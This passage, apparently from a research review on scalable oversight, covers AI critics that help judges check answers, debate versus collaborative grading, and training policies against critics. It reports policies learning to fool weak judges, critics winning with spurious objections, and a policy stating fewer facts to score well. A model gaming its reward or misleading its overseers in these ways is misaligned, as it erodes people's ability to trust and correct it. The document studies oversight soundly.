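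A critic also uses extra computation, and perhaps any second opinion would have helped as much. The researchers tested this with a second independent consultant. With the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 was 2.1 points higher than with one consultant, a difference well within chance, and still far lower than with a critic. With the smaller Qwen pair, it was 5.6 points lower than with one consultant, but the critic hadn't helped that pair either, so there was no gain to explain. The control therefore supports the value of an independent check in only one pairing, on code. It differs from double consultancy because the two consultants didn't have to argue for opposing answers.

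### A better critic and a judge who checks

The experts were better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, including the two where the critic didn't help, so that advantage alone doesn't predict success. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic has to be better than the judge at classifying the same answers. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, or better by less than a point of macro-F1.

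A later test fits this explanation. When the researchers replaced the Qwen judge with a model as large as the critic, the stronger judge found most of the errors without help, and the gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, or to a statistically insignificant 1.9 with the simpler prompt.

The judge also has to check the critic's claims. In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The program accepted any total of at least n, the number of nodes, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without the critic, the judge reran the problem's examples, found no error and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived it, tried a total of 3 with three nodes, saw that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program.

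In another problem, the program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the correct output was 1. The critic identified that input but misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss-20B judge responded with a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case. The program did not do this, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

The researchers had Claude Opus label samples of the judges' reasoning to see how common each pattern was. In the successful pairings, the judges did their own checking in 78% to 100% of correct verdicts, whether or not a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge showed a similar drop. No person checked these labels, but the differences are large enough that moderate labelling errors wouldn't remove them.

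Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The second condition is harder to interpret because, by the formula above, a judge who copied a good critic would also improve. But a judge who copies would also accept any flaw the critic invented, which a judge who checks can reject.

For human raters, the first condition suggests that critiques will help most on tasks where the critic is clearly better than the rater at spotting errors. A developer could measure this on a small set of answers with known verdicts. The second condition may be harder to meet, since the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study accepted a model's answers too readily even after 20 minutes of research.

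### Whether this is debate at all

In an online discussion, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the method was a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, because the critic could agree with the policy and had no reason to oppose it. The researcher argued that scalable oversight has to work on models that are trying to win. The team accepted that their procedure was collaborative, but said they had chosen it for a fair comparison with open consultancy and planned to train models in both adversarial and collaborative versions. In their proposed collaborative version, both models would lose reward if they agreed on a wrong answer.

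The results support the objection. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. With the larger Qwen pair, the critic's verdict was wrong on 10.7% of problems and the judge's on 12.1%, so a developer could have skipped the judge and used the critic's verdict as the reward. The reason to keep the judge is that someone other than the critic should decide, which matters only if the critic might mislead. The proposed penalty for joint errors has a similar limit, because in real use the judge would have to recognize a joint error before anyone could apply the penalty.

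The same researcher worried that macro-F1 favours debate, because it rewards a judge for splitting its verdicts more evenly, even if it is guessing. The drop in plain error rates largely addresses this concern. They fell from 19.5% to 12.1% for the larger Qwen pair, from 19.2% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 30.3% to 19.3% for Opus.

### Training a policy against a critic

Better labels should produce a more truthful policy, but they may not if the critic keeps making the same mistake. If it regularly objects to an unfamiliar but correct method, the policy will learn to avoid that method. The direct test would be to run RLHF twice, with and without critiques for the human raters, and compare how often the resulting policies are right. McAleese and colleagues call this the ideal evaluation but say it was too expensive. Like them, Elasky and colleagues measured only labels.

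The closest experiment used a model as the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained a policy against a persuasive critic with a word limit, the policy's accuracy on new mathematics problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with rewards based on the answer key. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. For a developer who can't tell when accuracy has peaked, this stability matters more than the two-point gain. Some of the stability may reflect slower training, because they cut the learning rate to a quarter when they added the critic and used only about half of each batch to train solutions, but the higher peak is harder to explain that way.

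Rebuttals did seem to matter here. The policy learned to fool an even weaker judge sooner, but letting the policy reply to the critic compensated for this. Elasky and colleagues' null result may therefore not carry over to training, where both sides adapt to the judge. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, in which a policy became more accurate while its critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

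Results are stronger when something more reliable than a persuadable judge checks the critic. In *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, 2025), a policy wrote short biographies and the critic named one fact in each that was likely to be wrong. An automatic checker compared that fact with Wikipedia. If it was false, the critic earned the reward; otherwise the policy did. For eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of correct facts rose from 65% to 89%. Training against a standard reward model reached only 72%. Training with every fact checked reached 87% but needed nearly six times as many checks. On programming benchmarks, the average gains were only 1.5 to 2.4 points.

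The method depends on the checker's verdicts and on continuing to train the critic. When the researchers replaced the verdicts with random ones, the policy ended slightly less accurate than it began. When they stopped training the critic, a smaller policy still reached a high share of correct facts, but partly by stating fewer facts. In the programming version, the share of the untrained critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42% to 34% over three rounds, because the policy had learned what that critic tested for.

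Shao and colleagues used their proof critic as the reward for a policy that writes proofs. With extensive search at inference, the policy solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as marked by human experts. The critic was first trained on expert marks, but the last two rounds used only automatic labels. To label a proof, the system generated many critiques and then checked whether the flaws they reported were real. The result shows that a policy can learn a difficult skill from a critic, but not how the policy would have done with ordinary ratings.

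*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) goes further and removes outside checks during training. The policy proposes changes to machine-learning methods, and a previously trained, frozen critic supplies all the reward. On deep-learning tasks, a 9-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 41.3 to 48.6. Training on real experimental results lowered it to 33.1, a surprising result that suggests the scores are noisy. A 35-billion-parameter policy improved from 40.4 to 44.5 on the same tasks and by a point or less on some others.

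These experiments show that training against a critic can make a policy more accurate, most clearly when an outside check decides whether the critic is right. Training with such a check is closer to training with verifiable rewards than to RLHF. Nobody has yet shown the same result for human raters who read critiques of answers they can't verify.

### When critic and policy share blind spots

The critic is often a copy of the policy or a closely related model, because few others know enough to check the answers. It may therefore make the same mistakes. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics agreed with between 22% and 53% of wrong solutions, depending on the pairing. Their reasoning usually started from the same premise as the solution. On the puzzles, for example, a critic would accept the rule the expert had inferred and check only that the expert had applied it correctly.

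A critic's agreement is some evidence that an answer is right. When the Opus 4.6 critic agreed with a solution, the solution was right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all solutions. But a rater who treated the agreement as confirmation would have approved a wrong solution in about a quarter of those cases.

Training can make the problem worse. Suppose a policy gives 20 wrong answers in 100. Ten contain careless errors, and the critic catches nine of these. The other ten come from a misunderstanding that the critic shares, and it catches only one. If training removes nine of the careless errors, 11 wrong answers remain, and the critic catches about 17% of them instead of half. The policy is much more accurate, but about nine wrong answers still get past the critic, compared with ten before training.

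A critic from another developer might help, but Elasky and colleagues only paired models from the same family. Training the writer and critic separately may also matter. Shao and colleagues found that a policy asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate critic easily found flaws.

A model may also detect a problem without being able to explain it. Saunders and colleagues had models choose the better of two summaries, either by estimating whether each was flawed or by writing critiques that people then assessed. The estimates led to better choices, and the gap did not appear to shrink with larger models. Some of the difference could come from cues such as writing style, which hint at quality without identifying a flaw. If the rest comes from knowledge of actual flaws, a rater who reads only the critique does not get that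 knowledge.
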